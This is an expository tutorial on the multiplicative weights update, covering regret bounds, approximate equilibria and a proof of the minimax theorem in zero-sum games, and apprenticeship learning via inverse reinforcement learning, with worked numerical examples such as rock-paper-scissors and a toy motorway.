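# Multiplicative weights methods for zero-sum games and inverse reinforcement learning

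## Zero-sum games, sequential decisions and learning from demonstrations

Multiplicative weights is a family of algorithms for choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of options. Each algorithm keeps a probability for every option and, after each round, multiplies it by a factor that is smaller the worse the option did. When both players of a zero-sum game (a game in which one player's loss is the other's gain) choose this way, their average play approaches an equilibrium. The method also applies to inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring the reward an expert is pursuing from the expert's behaviour. This problem can also be written as a zero-sum game, in which one player picks a reward and the other picks a way of behaving.

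### Matrix games

A two-player game with finitely many moves can be written as a table. One player picks a row and the other simultaneously picks a column, and the entry where they cross is the row player's loss. In a zero-sum game, the column player gains that amount. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) write rock-paper-scissors as the following loss matrix M, with 1 for a defeat, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a win.

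| Row player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Scissors | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

A single row or column is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution from which the player draws a move: p over the rows, q over the columns. The row player's expected loss is then

pᵀMq = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ M(i, j) qⱼ.

Suppose the row player favours rock, with p = (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). The row player's expected loss is 1/2 against rock, 5/8 against paper and 3/8 against scissors. The column player's best response, the strategy that does best against a fixed strategy of the opponent, is therefore to play paper every time.

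With pure strategies it matters a great deal who commits first. A row player who has to announce a move in advance loses 1; one who hears the column player's announcement loses 0. Randomising removes the difference. A row player who announces the uniform mixture (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) expects to lose exactly 1/2 whatever happens next, and a column player who announces it holds the row player to the same 1/2. John von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every finite matrix:

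min_p max_q pᵀMq = max_q min_p pᵀMq = v.

The outcome is the same whether the row player commits first (left) or the column player does (right). The number v is the value of the game, which is 1/2 here.

A pair of strategies (p∗, q∗) is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by switching alone. A game may have many equilibria. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, gives the example of sharing a cake, where one player cuts and the other chooses. The cutter's only optimal strategy is to cut evenly, but the chooser may take the larger piece with any probability from 1/2 to 1. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and combining a player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another also gives an equilibrium.

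Learning algorithms usually reach an equilibrium only approximately, so their analysis needs a measure of how far off they are. Comparing the current loss with v will not do. If both players always play rock, every round is a tie and the loss is exactly 1/2, yet each player would do better to switch to paper. The standard measure is the duality gap, the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to best responses:

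gap(p, q) = max_q′ pᵀMq′ − min_p′ p′ᵀMq.

For the two rock players, the gap is 1 − 0 = 1. When the rock-leaning player above faces a uniform opponent, the gap is 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8. The gap is zero exactly when the players are at equilibrium, and a gap of at most ε means neither player can gain more than ε by switching.

### Repeated play and regret

Linear programming can compute a minimax strategy, but Freund and Schapire point to three difficulties. The player may not know the game matrix M, M may be too large for the computation, and the opponent may not be adversarial, in which case a player using a minimax strategy misses easy gains. The player can't overcome these difficulties in a single round, but can learn over many rounds.

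In their model of repeated play, the learner chooses a mixed strategy pₜ in round t and the opponent chooses qₜ, possibly already knowing pₜ. The learner then observes a loss vector ℓₜ = Mqₜ, which lists what each row would have lost in that round, and suffers the loss pₜ·ℓₜ. Regret after T rounds is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single option in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i).

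If an opponent plays paper three times and then rock, a learner who mixes uniformly has an expected loss of 1/2 per round, or 2 in total. Always playing rock would have lost 3.5, always paper 1.5 and always scissors 1, so the learner's regret is 2 − 1 = 1. If the opponent keeps repeating these four moves, the learner's regret grows by 1 every four rounds, even though the uniform mixture is the equilibrium strategy. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret divided by the number of rounds T goes to zero as T grows, against any opponent.

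The benchmark is the best fixed move in hindsight because no learner could match the best move in each separate round. Against an opponent who draws moves uniformly at random, the best move in each round loses nothing, while a learner who moves before seeing the draw expects to lose 1/2 per round. The expected shortfall after T rounds is therefore T/2, whatever strategy the learner uses. Allowing fixed mixed strategies into the benchmark would not make it stronger. Total loss is linear in the probabilities, so, as *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) notes, some pure strategy always does as well in hindsight as the best fixed mixture.

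*Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster* (Koehler, 2026) explains why doing about as well as the best pure strategy is useful in rock-paper-scissors, even though every pure strategy does badly against an opponent who anticipates it. The best pure strategy is chosen in hindsight, given the moves the opponent has already made, and some pure strategy is always optimal against a fixed record of moves.

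Low regret requires randomness, or at least mixed strategies. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic rule fails in the worst case, including follow the leader, which plays the option with the smallest total loss so far. The opponent can predict the learner's choice and assign loss 1 to that option and 0 to all the others, so the learner's total loss over T rounds is T. At least one option is chosen in at most half the rounds, so its total loss is at most T/2, and the regret is at least T/2.

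Following the leader does work in some games. Orabona analyses one in which the learner guesses a target number between 0 and 1 each round, and its loss is the squared error. The leader is the average of the past targets, which moves by an amount of order 1/t in round t, and the regret is at most 4 + 4 ln T. In a matrix game, however, the leader can jump from one option to another after a single round. The multiplicative weights update avoids such jumps by shifting probability gradually.

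### Markov decision processes

In rock-paper-scissors the matrix stays the same from round to round. In driving, a choice made now affects which choices come later. The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a finite set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action in a state, a distribution D over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

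V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ], with t = 0, 1, 2, ….

A toy motorway has two states, right lane and left lane, and two actions, stay and change. Both actions always succeed here, but in general outcomes can be random. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test problems, an attempted move fails 30% of the time and results in a random move instead. The car starts in the right lane, and γ = 0.9. The "keep right" policy always stays in the right lane, while the "weave" policy changes lane at every step.

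The occupancy measure of a policy, written x(s, a), is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s (*Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, 2022). Keeping right puts 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 on the pair (right, stay). Weaving puts 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26 on (right, change) and 0.9 times that, about 4.74, on (left, change). Both policies have a total of 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Some authors multiply by 1 − γ so that the total is 1; *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, treats occupancies as relative frequencies.

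A policy's value is the sum over all state-action pairs of x(s, a) times the reward, where x already accounts for the expectation over infinite random sequences. Value is linear in the occupancy measure, although it is a complicated function of the policy's action probabilities, since changing an action in one state alters how often the car reaches the others. The possible occupancy measures form a convex set with flat faces, defined by one linear equation per state: discounted visits to s equal the probability of starting in s plus γ times the discounted flow into s from all pairs.

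An occupancy measure determines a policy, so the translation loses nothing. Dividing x(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in that state. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates a theorem from Puterman's textbook showing that this policy has exactly the original occupancy measure. The policy's actions are arbitrary in states it never reaches.

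### Feature expectations

Writing down a reward for every state is rarely practical. Abbeel and Ng say they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. The unknown weights w express how the driver trades off these features.

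The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted sums of its features,

μ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ],

a vector with one entry per feature. Value is then linear in μ, because the weights do not depend on time or chance and come out of the expectation:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π).

On the toy motorway, let the first feature be 1 in the right lane and 0 in the left, and let the second measure the room ahead, 0.2 in the right lane and 0.8 in the left. Keeping right has feature expectations (10, 2), and weaving has about (5.26, 4.84). With weights (0.5, 0.5), keeping right has value 6 and weaving 5.05. With weights (0.2, 0.8), keeping right has value 3.6 and weaving 4.93, so weaving is better. The two feature expectations of each policy are enough to compare the policies under any reward that is a weighted sum of these features.

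A mixed policy picks a policy at random from a list at the start of an episode and follows it to the end, much as a mixed strategy picks an action at random in a matrix game. Its feature expectations are the average of those of the listed policies, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a driver who tosses a fair coin before setting off, and then either keeps right or weaves for the whole journey, has feature expectations halfway between those of the two policies, about (7.63, 3.42).

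### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) poses the reverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives a formal version in which the learner has a Markov decision process without its reward, together with recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions, and must find the reward function that best explains those sequences.

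Many rewards can explain an expert's behaviour equally well, so "best explains" may not identify a single one. Suppose the expert on the toy motorway keeps right, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Keeping right is optimal whenever the right lane's reward, w₁ + 0.2w₂, is at least the left lane's, 0.8w₂. This holds for every w₁ from 0.375 to 1, and watching this expert drive for longer would not narrow the range. Without the restrictions on the weights, even a reward of zero everywhere fits because, as Arora and Doshi point out, it makes every policy optimal.

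So it helps to separate two aims. The first is to recover the expert's reward. This is what a scientist studying an animal's preferences would want, and it also has a practical attraction, because a reward can remain usable when a change in the environment makes the old policy useless. The second is to perform as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, and for that the ambiguity need not matter. Abbeel and Ng show why in one line. If a policy's feature expectations lie within distance ε of the expert's vector μ_E, then for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1,

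|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The policy's value is within ε of the expert's whichever of these rewards is the true one, so the learner does not need to identify it. On the toy motorway, a learner who keeps right does exactly as well as the expert under every candidate reward.

Imitation and reward recovery call for different tests. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures imitation by how far the learner's distribution over trajectories diverges from the expert's, and reward recovery by the error in the reward's parameters. To measure performance, Arora and Doshi favour the difference in value between the expert's policy and the learned one, both evaluated under the true reward. This difference can be zero even when the policies differ, provided both are optimal, but it can be computed only in experiments where the true reward is known.

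Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy to the expert's state-action pairs, without estimating a reward. Small errors can compound, because one wrong action may lead to states the expert's examples don't cover, and the learner has no estimated reward to use in planning a way back.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) combines these pieces into a single matrix game. The reward player picks non-negative weights w that sum to 1, so w is a mixed strategy over features. The policy player picks a mixed policy π. The reward player's loss is w·μ(π) − w·μ_E, the learner's advantage over the expert. The matrix has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, so 100 states and 4 actions give 4¹⁰⁰ columns, about 10⁶⁰. This matrix is too large to write down or solve by linear programming, but the two players can still play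 the game repeatedly if each has a rule for revising its strategy after every round. Multiplicative weights can serve as that rule for the reward player, and in other versions for the policy player as well.

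## The multiplicative weights update and its regret bound

### The update

Suppose a learner has n options. Before the first round, the learner fixes a learning rate η > 0 and gives every option i the weight w₁(i) = 1. Each round t then has four steps:

1. Add up the weights, Wₜ = Σᵢ wₜ(i), and set the probabilities pₜ(i) = wₜ(i) / Wₜ.
2. Draw an option from pₜ, or play pₜ itself as a mixed strategy.
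3. Observe the loss vector ℓₜ, whose entries lie between 0 and 1, and suffer the expected loss pₜ·ℓₜ.
4. Multiply each weight by a factor that shrinks as the loss grows: wₜ₊₁(i) = wₜ(i) · exp(−η ℓₜ(i)).

For example, if the opponent opens with paper in rock-paper-scissors, the losses for rock, scissors and paper are 1, 0 and 0.5. With η = 0.5, their weights change from 1 each to 0.607, 1 and 0.779. These add up to 2.385, so the new probabilities are about 0.2543, 0.4192 and 0.3265. The learner still plays rock about a quarter of the time, down from a third, whereas a learner who follows the leader would now play scissors every time.

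Suppose the opponent plays rock next, with losses (0.5, 1, 0). The probabilities become 0.2543, 0.3265 and 0.4192, the same three numbers with scissors and paper exchanged. This is no accident. If Lₜ(i) is the total loss of option i after t rounds, its weight is exp(−η Lₜ(i)), so

pₜ₊₁(i) / pₜ₊₁(j) = exp(−η (Lₜ(i) − Lₜ(j))).

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the options' total losses. The totals are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, half a unit apart, as they were after the first round. The order in which the losses arrived has no effect, and neither does a loss that falls equally on every option.

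One forerunner of the rule is Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, which predicted yes or no by a weighted vote of experts and cut the weight of each expert who was wrong. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method* (Arora, Hazan and Kale, 2012) explains that such a vote can make about twice as many mistakes as the best expert, and that following one expert drawn at random in proportion to weight removes the factor of two. *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1995) extended the rule from right-or-wrong predictions to any losses between 0 and 1 and named it Hedge. Its example is a gambler who divides each race's stake among friends according to how well they have been doing. The survey by Arora and colleagues collects versions that researchers found separately in machine learning, optimisation and game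 theory. It also describes the rule as a soft form of fictitious play, a method from the early 1950s in which each player best-responds to the opponent's past moves.

### Proof of the regret bound

For losses between 0 and 1, any η > 0 and any sequence of loss vectors,

Regret(T) ≤ ln(n)/η + ηT/8.

The proof traps the total weight after T rounds, W_end, between an upper and a lower bound. Since wₜ(i) = Wₜ pₜ(i), one round changes the total weight by the ratio

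Wₜ₊₁ / Wₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(−η ℓₜ(i)).

The right-hand side is the average of exp(−ηX), where X is the loss of an option drawn from pₜ. Hoeffding's lemma states that, for any random X between 0 and 1 with mean m,

E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ exp(−ηm + η²/8).

To see why, write f(η) = ln E[exp(−ηX)]. This function is zero at η = 0 and has slope −m there. Its second derivative is the variance of X after the probabilities are reweighted in proportion to exp(−ηX). Since X stays between 0 and 1, it is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, so this variance is at most 1/4. Therefore f(η) is at most −ηm + (1/2)(1/4)η², as the lemma states.

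In round t the mean m is the learner's expected loss pₜ·ℓₜ. Multiplying the ratios over all T rounds, from a starting total of n, gives the upper bound

W_end ≤ n · exp(−η Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ + η²T/8).

For the lower bound, let L∗ be the total loss of the best single option. The total weight is at least the weight of that option alone, so W_end ≥ exp(−η L∗). Putting the two together and taking logarithms,

−η L∗ ≤ ln n − η Σₜ pₜ·ℓₜ + η²T/8.

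Moving the learner's loss to the left and L∗ to the right, then dividing by η, gives the bound. In the worked example, the total weight fell from 3 to 2.385, a ratio of 0.795, which is below the lemma's upper bound of exp(−0.25 + 0.031) ≈ 0.804.

The argument holds wherever the losses come from. The opponent may know the algorithm and even pₜ. Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, notes that the opponent must not know the current round's random draw. He also cautions that regret is harder to interpret against an opponent who reacts. The benchmark uses the losses that actually occurred, but a learner who had stuck to one option might have faced different losses.

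De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, structure the proof around a "mix loss" for each round, −(1/η) ln(Wₜ₊₁/Wₜ). The total mix loss exceeds the best option's total loss by at most ln(n)/η, however long the game lasts. In any one round, the learner's expected loss exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8. So the bound includes ln(n)/η once, because the learner starts without knowing which option is best, and η/8 every round, because each round's losses change the probabilities.

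### Choosing the learning rate

Raising η lowers the one-off cost and increases the running cost. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln n / T), where the bound becomes

Regret(T) ≤ √(T ln n / 2).

With 3 options and 1,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.094 and the regret is at most about 23.4, or 0.023 per round. Other learning rates give weaker guarantees:

| η | ln(3)/η | 1000η/8 | Regret bound |
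|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 109.9 | 1.3 | 111.1 |
| 0.094 | 11.7 | 11.7 | 23.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 62.5 | 64.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 250 | 250.5 |

For comparison, a learner who mixes uniformly against an opponent repeating paper, paper, paper, rock has a regret of 250 over the same 1,000 rounds. The bound on average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. With three options, reducing it to 0.01 takes about 5,500 rounds.

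Textbooks often prove a slightly weaker result. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0. This gives a regret bound of ln(n)/η + ηT/2, which becomes √(2T ln n) after tuning η, twice the bound above. The simpler proof has the advantage of working for any non-negative losses whose squares stay small on average under pₜ.

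### Why the number of options enters only through its logarithm

The best option starts with 1/n of the total weight. If its total loss is then d lower than every other option's, each other option's weight is exp(−ηd) times the best option's weight. The best option has more than half the probability once d exceeds ln(n − 1)/η, so squaring the number of options only about doubles the required d.

With a million options instead of three, the bound for 1,000 rounds rises from 23 to 83. Even with the 4¹⁰⁰ policies of the earlier 100-state problem, it is only about 263, or 0.26 per round. But the basic algorithm is computationally impractical with so many options, because it stores and updates a separate weight for each.

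The bound depends on n only because the learner starts with equal weights. Freund and Schapire let the initial weights express a prior belief, which replaces ln n with ln(1/p₁(i)) in a comparison with option i. This is smaller for options with more initial weight. They also show that the bound improves when several options do well. If k options each have total loss at most L, the final sum of the weights is at least k·exp(−ηL), and the one-off term added to L in the bound falls to ln(n/k)/η. Adding a copy of every option therefore leaves this term unchanged, because n and k both double.

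### The matching lower bound

No algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(T ln n). Suppose fair coin tosses set every loss to 0 or 1. Any learner then has an expected loss of T/2, but the best option in hindsight has a lower expected loss. Each option's total loss has a standard deviation of √T/2, and the smallest of n independent totals lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations below the mean when n is large. The expected regret is therefore about √(T ln n / 2), which matches the upper bound. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* states precisely that the ratio of this regret to the upper bound tends to 1 as n and T go to infinity. Arora and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order for any n ≥ 2, with a much smaller constant.

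For small n, the coin-toss lower bound is well below the upper bound. With three options and 1,000 rounds, the luckiest option beats the average by only about 13, while the upper bound is 23. Another algorithm could in principle have regret well below the upper bound, but multiplicative weights can't. *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (Gravin, Peres and Sivan, 2016) shows that in long games, the worst-case regret of multiplicative weights with the best choice of η is √(T ln n / 2) for every even n. For odd n it is at least √(1 − 1/n²) times that, or 94% for three options.

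When there are two options, A and B, their opponent makes them take turns losing 1 for most of the game. After A loses, the learner gives B a probability of about 1/2 + η/4, and then B loses. Over each pair of rounds, the learner loses about 1 + η/4 while each option loses exactly 1, so regret grows by about η/8 per round. In the last T^(3/4) rounds, A loses every time and B never does. The learner's losses while the probability shifts to B add up to about ln(2)/η. Total regret is therefore about ηT/8 + ln(2)/η, which matches both terms of the regret bound.

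Changing η from round to round helps only to a limited extent. Gravin and colleagues prove that, for even n, any schedule of learning rates, including a random one, still has a worst-case regret of at least two-thirds of √(T ln n / 2) in long games.

### The same update as mirror descent

The exponential factor can look arbitrary. It follows from a natural trade-off between doing well on the latest losses and staying close to the current probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q:

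KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ p(i) ln(p(i)/q(i)).

It is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. Now let the learner choose the next distribution as

pₜ₊₁ = the p that minimises η p·ℓₜ + KL(p‖pₜ).

The probabilities must sum to 1, so introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to p(i) to zero:

η ℓₜ(i) + ln(p(i)/pₜ(i)) + 1 + λ = 0.

Solving for p(i) gives pₜ(i) exp(−η ℓₜ(i)) times a constant that is the same for every option. The probabilities must sum to 1, which determines the constant and gives the multiplicative weights update. The probabilities are positive without a separate constraint.

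In the worked example, keeping the uniform mixture gives an objective value of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, with no divergence. Moving entirely to scissors eliminates the loss but gives a divergence of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The update balances loss against divergence and gives a lower objective value of 0.229.

Mirror descent is the general method of minimising a linear loss plus a divergence from the current point. It also suggests a second proof of the regret bound, and Harvey gives one of this kind. Let z be any fixed distribution with which to compare the learner. The formula for the update and Hoeffding's lemma together give

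η (pₜ·ℓₜ − z·ℓₜ) ≤ KL(z‖pₜ) − KL(z‖pₜ₊₁) + η²/8.

Whenever the learner does noticeably worse than z, the next distribution is closer to z in KL divergence. This divergence starts at no more than ln n if p₁ is uniform, and it can't fall below zero, so the learner can't keep doing noticeably worse than z for long. Summing over rounds gives the earlier bound, with KL(z‖p₁) in place of ln n.

**Exponentiated gradient** extends multiplicative weights from linear losses to convex losses fₜ(p) by using the gradient gₜ of fₜ at pₜ as the loss vector. By convexity, fₜ(pₜ) − fₜ(z) ≤ gₜ·(pₜ − z) for any distribution z, so a regret bound for the linear losses gₜ·p also holds for fₜ. Arora and colleagues use a linear update factor instead of an exponential one and prove that the regret is at most 2ρ√(T ln n) if every gradient entry is at most ρ in absolute value. In a matrix game, exponentiated gradient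 and multiplicative weights are the same rule, because the gradient of pᵀMqₜ with respect to p is the loss vector Mqₜ.

**Additive gradient steps.** Replacing the KL divergence with half the squared Euclidean distance gives projected gradient descent. The learner subtracts ηℓₜ from the probabilities and moves to the nearest distribution. From the same uniform start and losses as before, this gives (0.083, 0.583, 0.333), a bigger change than the multiplicative update makes. If the opponent repeats paper, rock's probability falls to exactly zero, while multiplicative weights still gives it 0.186. *Exponentiated Gradient versus Gradient Descent for Linear Predictors* (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1997) compares the two updates for online prediction with linear models.

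The choice of distance matters most when there are many options. The usual analysis of additive steps depends on the Euclidean length of the loss vector, which can be as large as √n, and gives a regret bound of about √(nT). With a million options and 1,000 rounds, the additive bound is over 31,000, while the multiplicative bound is 83. The additive bound is useless here because no learner can lose more than 1,000.

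Arora and colleagues multiply each weight by the linear factor 1 − ηℓₜ(i), with η at most 1/2. When η is small, this nearly equals the exponential factor exp(−ηℓₜ(i)), since exp(−x) ≈ 1 − x for small x. At η = 0.5 the two factors differ visibly, and the linear factor gives the distribution (0.222, 0.444, 0.333) in the worked example. For non-negative losses, their regret bound is ln(n)/η + ηL∗, which is useful when the best option's total loss L∗ is small.

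The exponential factor also has a smaller regret bound when the best option loses little. Freund and Schapire write the rule with β = exp(−η). When the learner knows that the best option will lose at most L in total, they tune β so that the regret is at most √(2L ln n) + ln n. With L = 50 and three options, this is about 11.6, half the general bound for 1,000 rounds. Their analysis covers both kinds of factor because it allows any factor between βˡ and 1 − (1 − β)l for a loss l.

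### Where the guarantee breaks down

As η grows, multiplicative weights approaches follow the leader, whose worst-case regret is about T/2. In an example from de Rooij and colleagues, one option has losses 1/2, 0, 1, 0, 1, ... and the other has losses 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., so the leader after each round has a loss of 1 in the next. As η approaches zero, the probabilities stay close to uniform, and regret can again grow in proportion to T.

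Even the tuned learning rate can be too small when the losses are easy. Suppose one of three options never loses and the other two lose 1 every round. Following the leader, with an even split in the first round, loses 2/3 in total. Multiplicative weights with η = 0.094 loses about 12 before nearly all the probability has moved to the good option. De Rooij and colleagues' FlipFlop algorithm alternates between following the leader and a cautious form of Hedge. Its regret stays within a constant factor of follow the leader's, with a worst-case guarantee of order √(T ln n).

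The best η depends on T, which the learner may not know. Multiplicative weights with a constant η is not strictly a no-regret algorithm, because it can keep adding up to η/8 of regret per round. The learner can instead use the doubling trick, which restarts the algorithm at rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and tunes η to the length of each block. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* bounds the regret of this method at about 3.4 times that of a learner who knows T. The learner can also lower η gradually. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) restates a result that ηₜ = 2√(ln n / t) gives a regret of at most √(T ln n) for every T, which is √2 times the bound for a known T. When η changes, the learner has to recompute each weight from the total loss, as exp(−ηₜ Lₜ₋₁(i)), instead of multiplying the previous weight.

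The proof also needs losses within a known range. If they lie between a and a + b, the learner can subtract a and divide by b, and the regret bound grows by a factor of b. Feature expectations need this rescaling because they can be as large as 10 on the toy motorway. If the range is finite but unknown, the learner can use AdaHedge, the cautious form of Hedge inside FlipFlop. AdaHedge sets the learning rate to ln n divided by the cumulative mixability gap so far, and shifting or rescaling all losses doesn't change its probabilities. If losses have no upper limit, no regret bound can depend only on n and T, because a single round can add any amount to the regret.

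The update needs the loss of every option, but in the bandit problem the learner sees only the loss of the option it chose. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues introduced Exp3 in *Gambling in a rigged casino* (1995), which runs Hedge on estimated losses. In the version for losses, the learner divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that option and enters zero for all the others. An option with probability 0.25 and loss 1 has an estimate of 4 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which is right on average but noisy. The noise raises the bound from the simpler proof by a factor of √n, to √(2nT ln n), or about 81 for three options and 1,000 rounds. Auer and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than order √(nT), so the number of options matters far more with bandit feedback than when the learner sees every loss. The reward player in the demonstration game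 does not have this problem, because it can compute the loss of every feature from the feature expectations of the learner and the expert.

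## From low regret to an approximate equilibrium

### Adding the two players' regrets

A regret bound applies to one learner and holds whatever the opponent does. If both players of a zero-sum game have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium, as measured by the duality gap.

Let p₁, …, p_T and q₁, …, q_T be the strategies that the players use over T rounds, and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of the two lists. Write L̄ for the row player's average loss, (1/T) Σₜ pₜᵀMqₜ. A row player who had used the same p in every round would have lost pᵀMq̄ per round, because the loss is linear in the column player's strategy. Therefore

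row player's average regret = L̄ − min_p pᵀMq̄.

The column player gains what the row player loses, and a fixed q would have gained p̄ᵀMq per round:

column player's average regret = max_q p̄ᵀMq − L̄.

Adding the two lines cancels L̄ and leaves

max_q p̄ᵀMq − min_p pᵀMq̄ = gap(p̄, q̄).

So the duality gap of the average strategies equals the sum of the players' average regrets. Textbooks usually state this as an inequality because they have only upper bounds on the regrets. The cancellation depends on the game being zero-sum. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026) recall in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* that in other games, no-regret play leads only to a weaker coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players' moves may be correlated, and no player gains by committing in advance to a single move.

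If both players run multiplicative weights with tuned learning rates, on n rows and m columns with losses between 0 and 1, the regret bound gives

gap(p̄, q̄) ≤ √(ln n / (2T)) + √(ln m / (2T)).

For rock-paper-scissors, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes about 22,000 rounds. The guarantee applies only to the average strategies. The strategies in the latest round may be much further from equilibrium and can even move away from it.

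### When the column player best-responds

Freund and Schapire have only the row player use the learning rule. In each round, the column player sees pₜ and plays a best response to it. The regret bound holds even against an opponent who knows pₜ.

A column player who best-responds every round has no positive regret. Each qₜ gains at least as much against pₜ as any fixed q would, so the total gain is at least that of the best fixed q. The gap is then at most the row player's average regret:

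gap(p̄, q̄) ≤ √(ln n / (2T)).

Setting the right-hand side to ε gives the number of rounds for accuracy ε:

T = ln n / (2ε²), with η = 4ε.

Reaching accuracy 0.001 takes about 550,000 rounds in a game with three rows, while reaching accuracy 0.01 takes about 69,000 rounds in a game with a million rows. Arora and colleagues prove the same result for the linear update factor with T = 4 ln n / ε², which is eight times as many rounds.

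It follows that, whatever the opponent does, the row player loses at most v + ε by playing p̄ and the column player gains at least v − ε by playing q̄, where v is the value of the game. The row player can also use the strategy from a single round instead of the average. Arora and colleagues point out that the average loss L̄ is at most v + ε, so the loss in at least one round was no higher than that. Since the column player best-responded in that round, the row player's strategy pₜ is also approximately optimal.

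### A proof of the minimax theorem

The bound on the gap comes from the regret bound and the definition of a best response. Neither assumes that the game has a value, so the argument also proves von Neumann's theorem that

min_p max_q pᵀMq = max_q min_p pᵀMq.

The easy direction is that the max-min is at most the min-max, which means that a player never does worse by moving second. For any p′ and q′, min_p pᵀMq′ ≤ p′ᵀMq′ ≤ max_q p′ᵀMq. Choosing q′ to maximize the left end and p′ to minimize the right end gives the result.

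The other direction says that moving second brings no advantage either. Schapire and Ravi (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, derive it as a chain of inequalities. Let Δ be the bound on the row player's average regret after T rounds. Then

min_p max_q pᵀMq ≤ max_q p̄ᵀMq ≤ L̄ ≤ min_p pᵀMq̄ + Δ ≤ max_q min_p pᵀMq + Δ.

The first and last steps hold because p̄ and q̄ are particular strategies, which can do no better than the best ones. The step to L̄ holds because the column player best-responds, and the next step is the regret bound. Δ shrinks to zero as T grows, while the min-max and the max-min don't depend on T, so the min-max is at most the max-min. The reverse inequality always holds, so the two are equal.

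The proof shows that the value exists and constructs strategies that come within Δ of it. *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), the journal version of Freund and Schapire's work, bases the same proof on a regret analysis that uses KL divergence.

### A worked game

Suppose one player hides in one of two places and the other searches one of them. A search of the first place always finds someone hiding there. A search of the second succeeds only one time in three. The hider's losses are then

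M = [[1, 0], [0, 1/3]].

If the hider chooses the first place with probability a, searching there succeeds with probability a, and searching the second place succeeds with probability (1 − a)/3. Both probabilities equal 1/4 when a = 1/4. By the same calculation, the seeker should search the first place a quarter of the time, so the value of the game is 1/4.

Now let the hider run multiplicative weights with η = 0.5 against a best-responding seeker. What matters is the ratio of the first place's weight to the second's, which starts at 1. The seeker searches the first place whenever the ratio is above 1/3. Such a search multiplies the ratio by exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607, and a search of the second place multiplies it by exp(1/6) ≈ 1.181. The seeker searches the first place in rounds 1, 2 and 3, which takes the ratio down to 0.223, and then searches the second place three times. Three increases exactly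 cancel one decrease, so from round 3 onwards play repeats every four rounds:

| Round | Probability of hiding in the first place | Place searched | Probability of being found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2689 | first | 0.2689 |
| 4 | 0.1824 | second | 0.2725 |
| 5 | 0.2086 | second | 0.2638 |
| 6 | 0.2375 | second | 0.2542 |
| Average | 0.2244 | first, 1/4 of the time | 0.2649 |

Over a cycle, the seeker's average strategy is exactly the equilibrium strategy, (1/4, 3/4). The hider's average strategy puts probability 0.2244 on the first place, which is slightly too little. A seeker who knew this would always search the second place and succeed with probability 0.7756/3 ≈ 0.2585, compared with 0.25 at equilibrium.

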